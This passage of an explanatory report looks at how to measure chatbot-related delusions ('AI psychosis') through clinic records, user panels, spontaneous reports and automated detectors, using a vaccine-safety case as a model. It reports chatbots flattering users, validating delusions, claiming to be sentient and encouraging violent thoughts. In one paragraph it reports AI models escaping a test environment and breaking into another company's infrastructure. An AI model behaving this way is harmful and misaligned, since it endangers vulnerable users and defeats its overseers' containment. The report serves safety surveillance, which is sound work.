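In the AI psychosis group, 61% of patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those who had used chatbots in a neutral way and 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Everyone in this comparison had a psychotic disorder, so searching among psychotic patients doesn't by itself explain the difference. Chance alone is also an unlikely explanation, although with so few cases, the true share of first-episode patients in the AI psychosis group could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 76%. Part of the difference may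 arise because staff take a fuller history from new patients and so record more about chatbots.

Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. If that is right, programmes for first-episode patients would be good places to watch for AI psychosis. Their value depends on what share of Vanderbilt's patients were in a first episode. If 1% were, the rate of AI psychosis among them would be about 0.8%, 60 times the average for all patients.

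Even so, the study found only 28 cases. All but four came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a rate of about one a month. A network would need about 30 centres like Vanderbilt to record seven cases a week, the number expected in a random panel of 10,000. The network's cases would be diagnosed patients, though, while the panel's would be users whose messages contained possible signs of illness. Psychiatric News adds that the study came from a single centre and that nobody has clinically validated its rating system.

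The Danish researchers used a similar method. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, they searched more than ten million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 in a region of about 1.4 million people. The search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT, such as "ChatJPT". The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, discussed the cases on which they disagreed, and identified the 38 patients with apparent harm.

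Only 11 of these 38 cases involved delusions. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders, in which patients used chatbots to fixate on calories. The delusion cases alone made up about 0.02% of the patients, close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in apparently helpful ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

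Individual clinicians have reported very different numbers. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* mentions a Vanderbilt psychologist who, in one year, saw seven patients whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. That is a quarter of the number the record search found across the whole centre in more than three years. The article also cites a forensic psychiatrist in California who evaluated about 30 people accused of violent felonies and found that chatbots had intensified delusions in two of them before the crime.

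By contrast, John Torous never saw the wave of patients he had expected. He told the Harvard Gazette that people apply the label "AI psychosis" whenever AI is involved at all. University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* quotes a psychiatrist, Taylor, who had not yet treated anyone with psychosis triggered by a chatbot. A network of clinics would therefore need a common definition of AI psychosis and enough members that one unusual clinic could not dominate the results.

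Researchers would also have to choose clinics carefully. If a clinic volunteers because its staff have seen several cases, its probability of selection is unknown, so researchers can't weight its figures to represent a larger population. They could instead draw clinics at random from a national list and ask each one how many of its patients use chatbots.

### What the clinics don't record

A search of medical records can find only what a clinician has written down. In a Danish study, 126 of nearly 54,000 patients (about one in 430) had a note that mentioned a chatbot. Hospital staff did not routinely ask about chatbot use. Far more of the patients must have used a chatbot, since roughly a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT every week. Østergaard, who led the study, said it showed only the "tip of the iceberg", according to Aarhus University.

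The notes miss an unknown number of harmed patients. If 10% of the patients used chatbots, the notes would have captured about 2.3% of the users. If they captured the same share of harmful use, the true number of harmed patients would be about 1,600 (3% of all patients) instead of 38 (0.07%). This is probably much too high, since a clinician is more likely to write about a chatbot that has told a patient to stop eating than about one that has suggested a recipe. But we can't tell from the records where the true rate falls between 0.07% and 3%.

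The obvious remedy is to ask every patient about chatbot use. Shen and colleagues, whose tests of ChatGPT with psychotic prompts are described in Psychiatric News, call for clinicians to ask routinely, and Taylor has started asking his own patients. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests asking which models patients use, why and how often they use them, and how this use affects their work and relationships.

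An ordinary clinic can ask such questions. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, collected information on chatbot use from consecutive patients at a German outpatient clinic for six months. Taking patients in order of arrival prevents staff from picking out those who already seem to have a problem and gives the study a clear denominator.

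Patients may not answer questions fully. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that some patients admit to using a chatbot but leave out what they told it. A clinic could ask to see the conversations, and psychiatrists at UCSF hope that chat logs will explain more about how these illnesses develop. But a patient who believes that the clinic is part of a plot may well refuse.

Researchers define high-risk groups by the cases they already know, which are mostly those that reached a psychiatrist. If they then sample only psychiatric patients, every new case will seem to confirm that the harm occurs among them. Some of the people the Vanderbilt psychologist saw had no history of mental illness, so a screen based on past diagnoses would have missed them.

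Many affected users will never see a psychiatrist. Someone who spends his savings on a worthless invention that a chatbot praised may go to a debt adviser or a divorce lawyer instead. Most people who develop psychosis have never been patients of the specialist services for those at high risk. If a new model began to harm ordinary users, cases outside the high-risk group could double, raising the total by 40%, without the clinics seeing any change.

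The best protection is a random sample of users alongside the targeted sample, as in Tianjin. Even a small random sample can reveal a serious mistake about where the harm is. Among 5,000 random users, about 4,900 would be outside the high-risk group. If their weekly rate were 0.2% instead of the assumed 0.029%, about ten cases would appear among them each week, and researchers would soon see that they had defined the high-risk group too narrowly.

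Confirming the assumption takes more people. At a rate of 0.029%, those 4,900 users would average 1.4 cases a week, with a one-in-four chance of none in any given week. By the rule of three, a week without cases would only rule out rates above 0.06%, twice the assumed rate. Researchers would need about 10,500 people from outside the high-risk group to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case among them. That is more than the whole panel in the running example. A research group that can't afford this could ask a chatbot company to run the same detector on a random sample of its users, and spend its own money on the clinics.

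## The case for collecting reports from those affected

Clinics and chatbot companies can search their records only for a harm that somebody has already noticed. Users, relatives or doctors are often the first to notice, and they can report it without waiting for a study. Because these reports come from the whole population, even a very rare harm can produce enough of them to attract attention.

A panel of 10,000 users would almost certainly miss a new harm that affects one user in a million each week. But ChatGPT now has more than 900 million weekly users, so about 900 of them would be affected. If one case in 50 led to a spontaneous report, an agency that collected reports about ChatGPT would receive about 18 in the first week. The agency couldn't calculate a rate from these reports, but if the harm was striking, a reader who saw several similar accounts would have good reason to investigate.

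### How 15 reports stopped a vaccine

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea and vomiting in young children. In the 1990s it hospitalised about 50,000 American children each year. The first vaccine against it, RotaShield, received its US licence on 31 August 1998.

In trials of this and similar vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with one of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the CDC, the US public health agency. As a precaution, the package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect and included a request for doctors to report cases.

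Those reports went to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which CDC runs with the FDA. Anyone can send in a report, and manufacturers must pass on every one they receive. According to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, VAERS received ten reports between December 1998 and early June 1999 of intussusception after RotaShield. In the previous eight years it had received four for all other vaccines. Most of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, usually the first. By early July VAERS had 15 reports, and on 16 July CDC recommended that doctors suspend use of the vaccine.

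The evidence was still weak, as CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* shows. Hospital records from New York gave a background rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses of RotaShield, so the number of cases expected by chance in the week after a dose was:

1,500,000 × (1/52) × (51/100,000) ≈ 15

VAERS had 11 such cases from those doses, slightly fewer than expected by chance alone. CDC was still worried because many cases are never reported to VAERS.

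Two small studies also suggested that RotaShield raised the risk of intussusception. Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider, had given the vaccine to 9,802 infants in northern California, about as many as the panel in the running example has users. Three of them developed intussusception, one within a week of a dose. The risk in that week appeared to be 5.7 times the normal risk, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, five of 18 infants with intussusception had received the vaccine. CDC decided not to wait for better evidence, partly because the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

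Larger studies soon confirmed the danger. Researchers compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who didn't and estimated that RotaShield multiplied the risk by 37 between three and seven days after the first dose. Overall, the vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999.

The next vaccine, RotaTeq, needed a much larger trial. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, report that most new vaccines are tested in 5,000 to 10,000 people. RotaTeq's manufacturer planned for 60,000 infants, half of them on a placebo. Even if the vaccine was harmless, the planners expected about eight cases of intussusception during the relevant periods.

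With so few cases, the trial could not rule out a small increase in risk, so its designers required only that the upper limit of the 95% interval be no more than ten times the placebo group's risk. After every case, an independent board also checked whether the vaccinated group had significantly more cases than the placebo group. The first 60,000 infants didn't provide enough evidence, so the company enrolled another 10,000. The trial took four years and covered 11 countries. In simulations, a vaccine as dangerous as RotaShield would have triggered the board's warning at least 85% of the time.

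The table shows why size mattered so much. It assumes one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The last row gives a range because each infant could receive up to three doses.

| Group | Vaccinated infants | Expected extra cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before RotaShield's licence | 10,054 | 1 |
| Kaiser Permanente, northern California | 9,802 | 1 |
| RotaTeq trial | About 35,000 | 3.5 |
| All US infants given RotaShield by June 1999 | 500,000 to 1.5 million | 50 to 150 |

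RotaTeq passed its trial, but *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024* reports that surveillance after licensing found a small risk of intussusception, with one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants. At that rate, the trial would have been expected to include less than one extra case.

RotaShield was an unusually favourable case for a reporting system, however. Infants received it on a known date, so a cluster of illness in the following week was evidence that the vaccine was responsible. An X-ray could also confirm intussusception. Most people with chatbot-related delusions use a chatbot every day, so their illness will nearly always begin within a week of using one, whatever the cause. CDC also warns that slowly developing disorders are much harder to connect with a vaccine, and delusion reinforcement often develops over weeks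 or months.

### What the chatbot reports contain

The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected some of the first reports of harm involving chatbots. Between August 2025 and February 2026, it invited people to describe harm through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these accounts. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90.

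Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account, and a third rater settled their disagreements. They found delusions in 102 accounts, or 55%. In 50 of these, the chatbot had apparently validated the user's beliefs. Grandiose delusions, such as believing one has a special mission, were more common (58 cases) than persecutory ones (35). In 47 cases, the user believed the AI was conscious.

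Many of the consequences were severe. A third of the 185 accounts described a relationship breaking down, and 17% described losing a job. Four relatives or other second-hand reporters described a death by suicide. Only 6% of the accounts mentioned an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, so a search confined to people already in treatment for psychosis would probably miss many cases, although some reporters may have left out a diagnosis.

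Chat logs can add details that a person's account leaves out. In the 19 logs collected by Moore and colleagues and published in March 2026, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement), and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

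Even one well-documented case proves that a sequence of events can happen, and several similar cases suggest what to look for next. A company can turn such patterns into warning signs for an automatic detector, and a research group can ask its panel members about them.

The percentages are harder to interpret because they describe only people who came forward. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion, so the presence of delusions in all 19 does not show how often they occur among people who feel harmed by a chatbot. To learn how far the 80% for sycophancy exceeds the usual level, researchers would need to grade unharmed users' conversations in the same way, and a panel could supply those conversations.

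The reports also can't show which chatbot is most dangerous. ChatGPT appears in 126 of the 185 reports and Claude in seven, but ChatGPT has far more users. Dividing the 102 reports of delusions by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would give a meaningless rate of about one in nine million. OpenAI's own percentage implies that about 630,000 users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week. The reports only set a minimum for the number of people who believe that a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them.

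The two collections can't be added together to raise that minimum either, because the same person may appear in both. Moore and colleagues obtained some of their logs through the Human Line Project.

### From a report to a warning

A reporting system has to turn many accounts from affected people into a decision about whether to act. Suppose a regulator wanted to build one for chatbots.

Collecting useful reports would start with a form that has fields for the chatbot and its version, the dates when use and symptoms began, and the conversations, if the reporter has them. The Human Line Project's form for relatives had a question about which platform the person used but none about the version. Without the version, it is difficult to link a cluster of cases to a particular update.

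Staff would then remove duplicates. A mother, a psychiatrist and a lawyer might all report the same person's case, and three reports of one case can look like a pattern. Vaccine researchers match reports by birth date, sex, place and date of diagnosis. The Human Line Project removed these details before sharing its accounts, which protected people's privacy but prevented anyone from matching the accounts with other collections. A trusted intermediary could instead give each person the same code in every database. Removing duplicates, empty forms and accounts with too little detail reduced the Human Line Project's 237 responses to the 185 that researchers analysed.

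If more reports arrive than the staff can investigate, they must choose which to read first. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated an agency with enough staff for half of its work. Each month it received an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised crowdsourcing projects and five from experts. The simulation gave each report a priority score:

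priority = ln(1 + a × d)

Here, a is how easily people encounter the problem, from 0 to 1, and d is the damage it could do. The researchers compared four ways to choose reports. When the agency took the highest scores first, the average potential damage of the problems it handled was 559 on the model's scale. Balancing the scores against variety in the types of risk gave 458. Choosing at random gave 205, and working in order of arrival gave 181.

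The researchers then let the agency's choices affect later reports. Experts sent more reports because the agency dealt with more of theirs, while ordinary users became discouraged and sent fewer. The problems that ordinary users had reported became common again.

Part of this result follows from the researchers' assumptions. They set the damage scale for expert reports five times as high as for reports from ordinary users, so a system that prioritises high-damage reports was bound to favour experts. When an AI reinforces a user's delusions, the most serious reports may come from parents and partners. An agency could avoid the bias by scoring reports on the outcome, such as a death or hospital admission, rather than on who sent them. It could also set aside some staff time to review a random sample of low-scoring reports, where an unfamiliar harm might first appear.

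A clinician would next check whether the selected cases are real. CDC telephoned doctors and parents, and X-rays had confirmed all 15 of the first RotaShield cases. Delusions are harder to confirm from a short written account. Before the third rater stepped in, the raters in Morrin and colleagues' study agreed on 71% of accounts when judging whether delusions were present. Their kappa was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters had no contact details, so they couldn't ask anyone for more information. A regulator could ask reporters for permission to call them and to read the conversations.

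### Comparing reports with what chance would produce

The regulator would then compare the number of confirmed cases with the number expected by chance, as the CDC did. To calculate the expected number, it would need the number of users and their background rate of psychosis, which is hard to establish.

Drug regulators have a method for when they don't know how many people took a medicine. The proportional reporting ratio compares the mix of complaints about one product with the mix for all the others. Suppose that a database contains these reports:

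| Product | Reports of delusions | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new chatbot | 6 | 30 | 20% |
| All other chatbots | 100 | 2,000 | 5% |

The ratio is:

(6/30) / (100/2,000) = 4

Delusions make up four times as large a share of the reports about the new chatbot. To calculate a 95% confidence interval, multiply and divide the ratio by:

exp(1.96 × √(1/6 − 1/30 + 1/100 − 1/2,000)) ≈ 2.1

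The interval runs from 1.9 to 8.4. A common rule of thumb is that a ratio of at least 2, from at least three reports, is a possible signal if a statistical test also suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. Six reports can therefore be enough to justify an investigation.

A ratio of 4 does not mean that the new chatbot is four times as dangerous. If its price rose and 90 users complained about that, delusions would make up six of 120 reports, or 5%, and the ratio would fall to 1 even though the chatbot was no safer.

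For this method to work, a regulator also needs to collect complaints of every kind, not only reports of psychological harm. Delusions appeared in 55% of the Human Line Project accounts. If they appeared in the same share of reports about every other chatbot, a chatbot whose reports all described delusions would have a ratio of only 1.8, below the usual threshold.

If the signal passed these checks, the regulator would send the company an anonymised description of the cases and ask it to search its platform for the same pattern. CDC similarly used the first VAERS reports to justify two large studies, and alerted its vaccine advisers about two weeks after the tenth report. A chatbot company could run its search much faster than CDC could trace infants. If the cases followed an update, the company could also restore the earlier version while it investigated.

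### Missing reports and sudden surges

Critics can point out that most people never send spontaneous reports. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) estimates that 47% of intussusception cases after RotaShield reached VAERS. It used capture–recapture, which compares independent lists of cases. For example, if hospital records contained 40 cases and 19 of them were also in VAERS, VAERS would have caught about 47% of cases.

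But even this estimate must include reports that arrived after the vaccine was in the news. The researchers identified 84 cases in 19 states between December 1998 and June 1999. When CDC suspended the vaccine, it had only 15 reports from the whole country, equivalent to at most 18% of those cases, so the reporting system had signaled a problem while missing most of the cases. At an 18% reporting rate, the 11 reported cases in the week after a dose would represent about 60, four times the number expected by chance.

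Researchers could use the same method for chatbots by checking how many of the patients found in a search of clinical records had also been reported to a regulator or support group. This would overestimate the share of cases reported if severe cases were more likely to appear on both lists. Some people would probably be missing from both. Users who have lost insight may not recognise that anything is wrong, and those who have cut off friends and family may have no one to file a report for them.

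News coverage, by contrast, prompts more reports. By the end of 1999, VAERS had 112 reports of intussusception in infants who had fallen ill before mid-August, more than seven times as many as it had in early July. Investigators confirmed 98 of them, so most of the increase was real cases that nobody had reported earlier. But a graph of reports by arrival date would have made the problem appear to grow rapidly after doctors had stopped giving the vaccine.

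The usual remedy is to plot cases by when the illness began. Morrin and colleagues had onset dates for 86 accounts, most of them in the second and third quarters of 2025. In April that year, OpenAI introduced memory across chats and acknowledged that an update to GPT-4o had made the model excessively sycophantic. These changes could explain the cluster, but the researchers note that growing use of chatbots could too. The form also opened in August 2025, when those months were fresh in people's minds.

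News coverage can also distort the proportional reporting ratio. If an article about delusions prompted 12 more people to report them for the new chatbot in the table, delusions would make up 18 of its 42 reports. The ratio would rise from 4 to 8.6 even though no more people had been harmed. A regulator could calculate the ratio separately for reports sent before and after the article, and ask each person who filed a report when they first suspected the chatbot.

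### Who has to report

As of July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that includes the most capable models. The reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026.

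Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). A company that signs it has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must also look for incidents in news reports, social media, research, and incident databases, and tell users how to report them.

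Some of the Human Line Project cases, such as those that ended in hospitalization or death, might therefore be reportable if they involved a model covered by the code and the company knew about them. But the code's reporting rules don't require anyone to publish the reports, so outside researchers may never learn how many there are.

Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that an incident can count as serious even if the system led to harm only indirectly. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the draft guidance applies only to Article 73. It therefore doesn't help a chatbot company decide when a user's delusion is serious enough to report under Article 55. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025*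 (2025) also points out that the Act doesn't require reports of less serious incidents.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes amendments, in force since July 2026, that postpone the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its date may not have changed. But the postponed sections define high-risk systems, so it is unclear what a company would have to report before then. The amendments also put the AI Office in charge of incident reports about systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

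OpenAI has already reported one incident to the AI Office. In July 2026, its models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. Unlike the break-in, which had a clear date and an obvious victim, a delusion can build up over months, and the company may not hear about it until a family sues.

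California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe how they respond to suicidal thoughts. The count could rise because more users are in distress or because the operator's detector has become more sensitive. The reports don't cover delusions, and operators don't have to include their number of users, so readers won't be able to calculate the number of referrals per user from the reports alone.

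## Telling real cases from false alarms

A spontaneous report begins with someone who believes a chatbot has done harm. A user panel or a company instead has to search for cases among thousands of people, most of whom are well, and its software will flag some of the well people by mistake. When only 0.07% of people are affected, these false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

### How many flags are real

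Let p be the share of users affected, Se the detector's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The share of flagged users who are real cases, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, is:

Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a panel of 10,000, seven people are affected in a given week, and the detector flags about six of them. It also flags 1% of the other 9,993, or about 100 people, so only 6% of the people it flags are affected.

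| Specificity | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Share of panel flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 500 | 1% | 5.1% |
| 99% | 6 | 100 | 6% | 1.06% |
| 99.9% | 6 | 10 | 39% | 0.16% |
| 99.99% | 6 | 1 | 86% | 0.07% |

Higher sensitivity hardly reduces the share of flags that are false alarms. At 99% specificity, even a detector that caught every case would be wrong about more than 93% of the people it flagged. A detector with 90% sensitivity needs a specificity of about 99.94% for half of its flags to be correct.

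A larger share of the same detector's flags would be real where the harm is more common. In the high-risk group of the earlier example, where 2.1% of users are affected each week, 66% of flags would be real at 99% specificity. This is another advantage of sampling high-risk groups, although specificity would probably be lower there, since someone whose delusions have nothing to do with a chatbot may still write messages that look like delusion reinforcement.

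Specificity also depends on whether it is measured per message or per user. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, a specificity of 99.99% per message. If the errors are independent, a user who sends 100 harmless messages a week has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag that week, so the specificity per user is only about 99%. A company that tests its detector on single messages but publishes the share of users flagged could greatly underestimate its false alarms.

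### Correcting the observed rate

If researchers know how often a detector makes each kind of error, they can correct for both. The share of users flagged, a, combines real cases and false alarms:

a = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving this for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction when a language model does the grading, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from human-labelled examples.

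In the panel with 99% specificity, the detector flags 1.062% of members, and the formula correctly returns a rate of 0.07%. If the researchers believed the specificity was 99.1%, they would get 0.18%, more than two and a half times the true rate. If they believed it was 98.9%, they would get −0.04%, which is impossible. The estimate changes this much because an error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity is larger than the true rate.

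A larger sample does not correct this error. With the mistaken figure of 99.1%, a panel of 10,000 would give an estimate of 0.18%, plus or minus 0.23 percentage points, a range that includes the true rate. A company that scanned 8 million users would get a 95% confidence interval from 0.17% to 0.19%, which is much narrower but excludes the true rate.

Researchers who grade with language models have already run into this problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether titles that models recommended were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated specificity from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 94 negative examples, and its model classified 91 correctly, a specificity of 96.8%. Its correction therefore returns zero whenever the observed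 rate is below 3.2%. With that detector, a harm that affected 0.07% of users would be undetectable.

A detector with low sensitivity undercounts real cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated judge of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault it should have found, and in one set of conversations it flagged nothing. No formula can recover a rate from zero flags, so a company that reports almost no cases needs to show that its detector can find them.

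To measure a rate of 0.07% to within a fifth using a detector with a specificity of about 99.9%, researchers would need to label roughly 240,000 unaffected users just to estimate the false-positive rate precisely enough. If the specificity were 99.99%, they would need about 24,000.

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, does something similar. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policies, while people check a random subsample. The team watches false positives at least as closely as missed cases. Its rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a measured rate of 0.07%, the threshold would be about 0.007%, so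 a company could skip the correction only if its detector's specificity was above about 99.993%.

### How accurate the existing detectors are

In a footnote to the post that contains the 0.07% figure, OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But the post does not give the detector's sensitivity or specificity. Neither does OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports scores for ChatGPT's replies to deliberately difficult prompts.

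If OpenAI's published figure of 0.07% is simply the share of users flagged, false alarms can't have exceeded 0.07% of users, so the detector's specificity must be at least about 99.93%. Even at a specificity of 99.95%, more than two thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms, and the true rate would be little more than 0.02%. If the detector instead made no false alarms but missed half of the cases, the true rate would be 0.14%.

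OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether a reply was desirable. This suggests that a detector of harmful replies would be hard to validate, because the experts who would supply the correct answers often disagree. The agreement rate doesn't measure the accuracy of the 0.07% figure, because the clinicians weren't judging whether users showed signs of psychosis.

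Anthropic has published more about its detectors. Sharma and colleagues tested their small screening model on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, and it kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. The larger model decided which were relevant, so the test shows only how well the small model predicted the larger one's judgments. The screen let through 21.6% of the test conversations but only 7.4% of the 1.5 million in the main study. The two samples were evidently very different, so the share of relevant conversations lost in ordinary use may have been larger or smaller than in the test.

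To test the larger model, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, such as reality distortion potential and the user's vulnerability. The model's ratings matched the person's severity level for 74% of these 350 ratings and were within one level for 96%.

The 96% is of little use for estimating false alarms because it counts any rating within one level as a success. If the model rates a moderate conversation severe, that rating counts as a success here but is a false positive in the published rate of severe cases. A model that rated severe conversations correctly and all others one level too high would score 100% on this test. It would also rate every moderate case severe, which in the main study could have raised the number of conversations with severe reality distortion potential from 1,140 to about 7,200.

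Fifty conversations are also too few to measure the false-positive rate. Even if none of them had been severe and the model had made no mistakes, the false-positive rate could still be up to 6% by the rule of three, nearly 80 times the published rate of severe cases. Sharma and colleagues deliberately included extra conversations that seemed severe, which is sensible for testing sensitivity but leaves even fewer for testing specificity.

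They had even less evidence that their detector of actual distortion was accurate, having refined it on only a handful of real examples. They argue that a detector prone to false positives would have produced many spurious cases when they scanned a large dataset. This rules out a high false-positive rate, but the detector found signs of actual reality distortion in only 0.048% of conversations, so even a false-positive rate of 0.03% would make most of those findings wrong. Reading a few hundred of the flagged conversations would test this, but the study's privacy rules did not allow it without the users' permission.

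Moore and colleagues, who studied the chat logs of 19 harmed users, compared their detector with human readers. A language model scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each of 28 descriptions, such as "user endorses a delusion". A score of at least seven, or nine for some descriptions, counted as a flag. For each description, three people judged ten flagged messages and ten random ones without seeing the model's answers. The model agreed with the majority of the human raters on 77.9% of the 560 messages. Its kappa was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the human raters.

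Over the whole set, the model appeared to catch 96% of the true examples. But half of the messages were there because the model had flagged them, which left few opportunities to discover what it had missed. The random messages give a less flattering picture:

| Result | All 560 messages | 280 random messages |
|---|---|---|
| True examples caught | 96% | 76% |
| Other messages wrongly flagged | 31% | 12% |
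| Flags that were correct | 61% | 39% |

For messages in which users endorsed a delusion, two thirds of the flags were correct. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, which uses the same method, gives the same figure, but it rests on only 20 messages from people who wrote delusional messages very often. If a detector had the error rates in the last column and only 0.07% of messages were delusional, about one flag in 220 would be correct.

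That is probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic. A model is less likely to label a recipe request as delusional than to label a harmless message that way when it comes from someone who discusses cosmic missions every day. Moore and colleagues also designed their method to describe these logs, not to find delusional conversations among the general public.

### False answers in surveys

A panel could ask its members whether a chatbot has harmed them instead of using software. But some people answer surveys carelessly, as a joke, or as fast as possible to collect the payment. Such answers distort estimates of rare experiences much more than estimates of common ones. If 2% of a panel of 10,000 answered a yes-or-no question at random, about 100 people would falsely report harm, compared with seven real cases.

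Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a 2022 survey of people who had volunteered online, in which 12% of adults under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share rounds to zero. In another opt-in poll, 20% of under-30s agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a panel recruited at random by mail.

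The problem persists. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a survey of 11,114 American adults from November 2024. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had invented. Altogether, 18% gave an impossible answer to at least one of four trap questions.

Mercer then compared three ways to remove these people. One sign of false answers was saying yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, many about uncommon experiences.

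| Method | Respondents removed | Share of the rest who said yes to at least ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% |
| Commercial screening service | 48% | 2% |
| Matching names and addresses to voter records | 64% | 12% |

Matching made the problem worse because it removed many honest people who had declined to give their details. So a chatbot panel that asks for names to link health records can't assume that the people who agree are the most truthful. Trap questions worked best on this measure, but even the 1% who remained would far outnumber the real cases.

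These results bear on the few surveys of chatbot-related delusions. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 on Prolific in July 2025. Of the 846 who had used generative AI, 241 scored high on a screening questionnaire for psychosis risk. Everyone was asked whether they agreed with 16 statements about AI.

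| Statement | Agreed, low risk | Agreed, elevated risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI is being used by others to harm me | 2.8% | 13.7% |
| AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me | 3.1% | 17.0% |
| AI can reveal that I am a special, unique or powerful person | 8.8% | 28.2% |
| AI systems are an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 14.7% | 30.7% |

Across both groups, 7.1% agreed with the second statement, about 100 times OpenAI's weekly share. The two numbers measure different things, since the survey did not ask about a particular week and agreement with a statement isn't a diagnosis. The last statement could also be an ordinary political opinion.

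Buck and Maheux removed 44 people who failed at least one of two attention checks, but standard checks miss many false answers. People who agree with everything would score high on both the psychosis questionnaire and the AI statements. This could explain part of the difference between the groups, though probably not all of it, and the survey can't show how much. Researchers could repeat the survey with trap questions and ask everyone who agreed with a statement to describe what happened. In a panel with donated chat histories, they could also look for the conversation each person described.

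### Reviewing the flags

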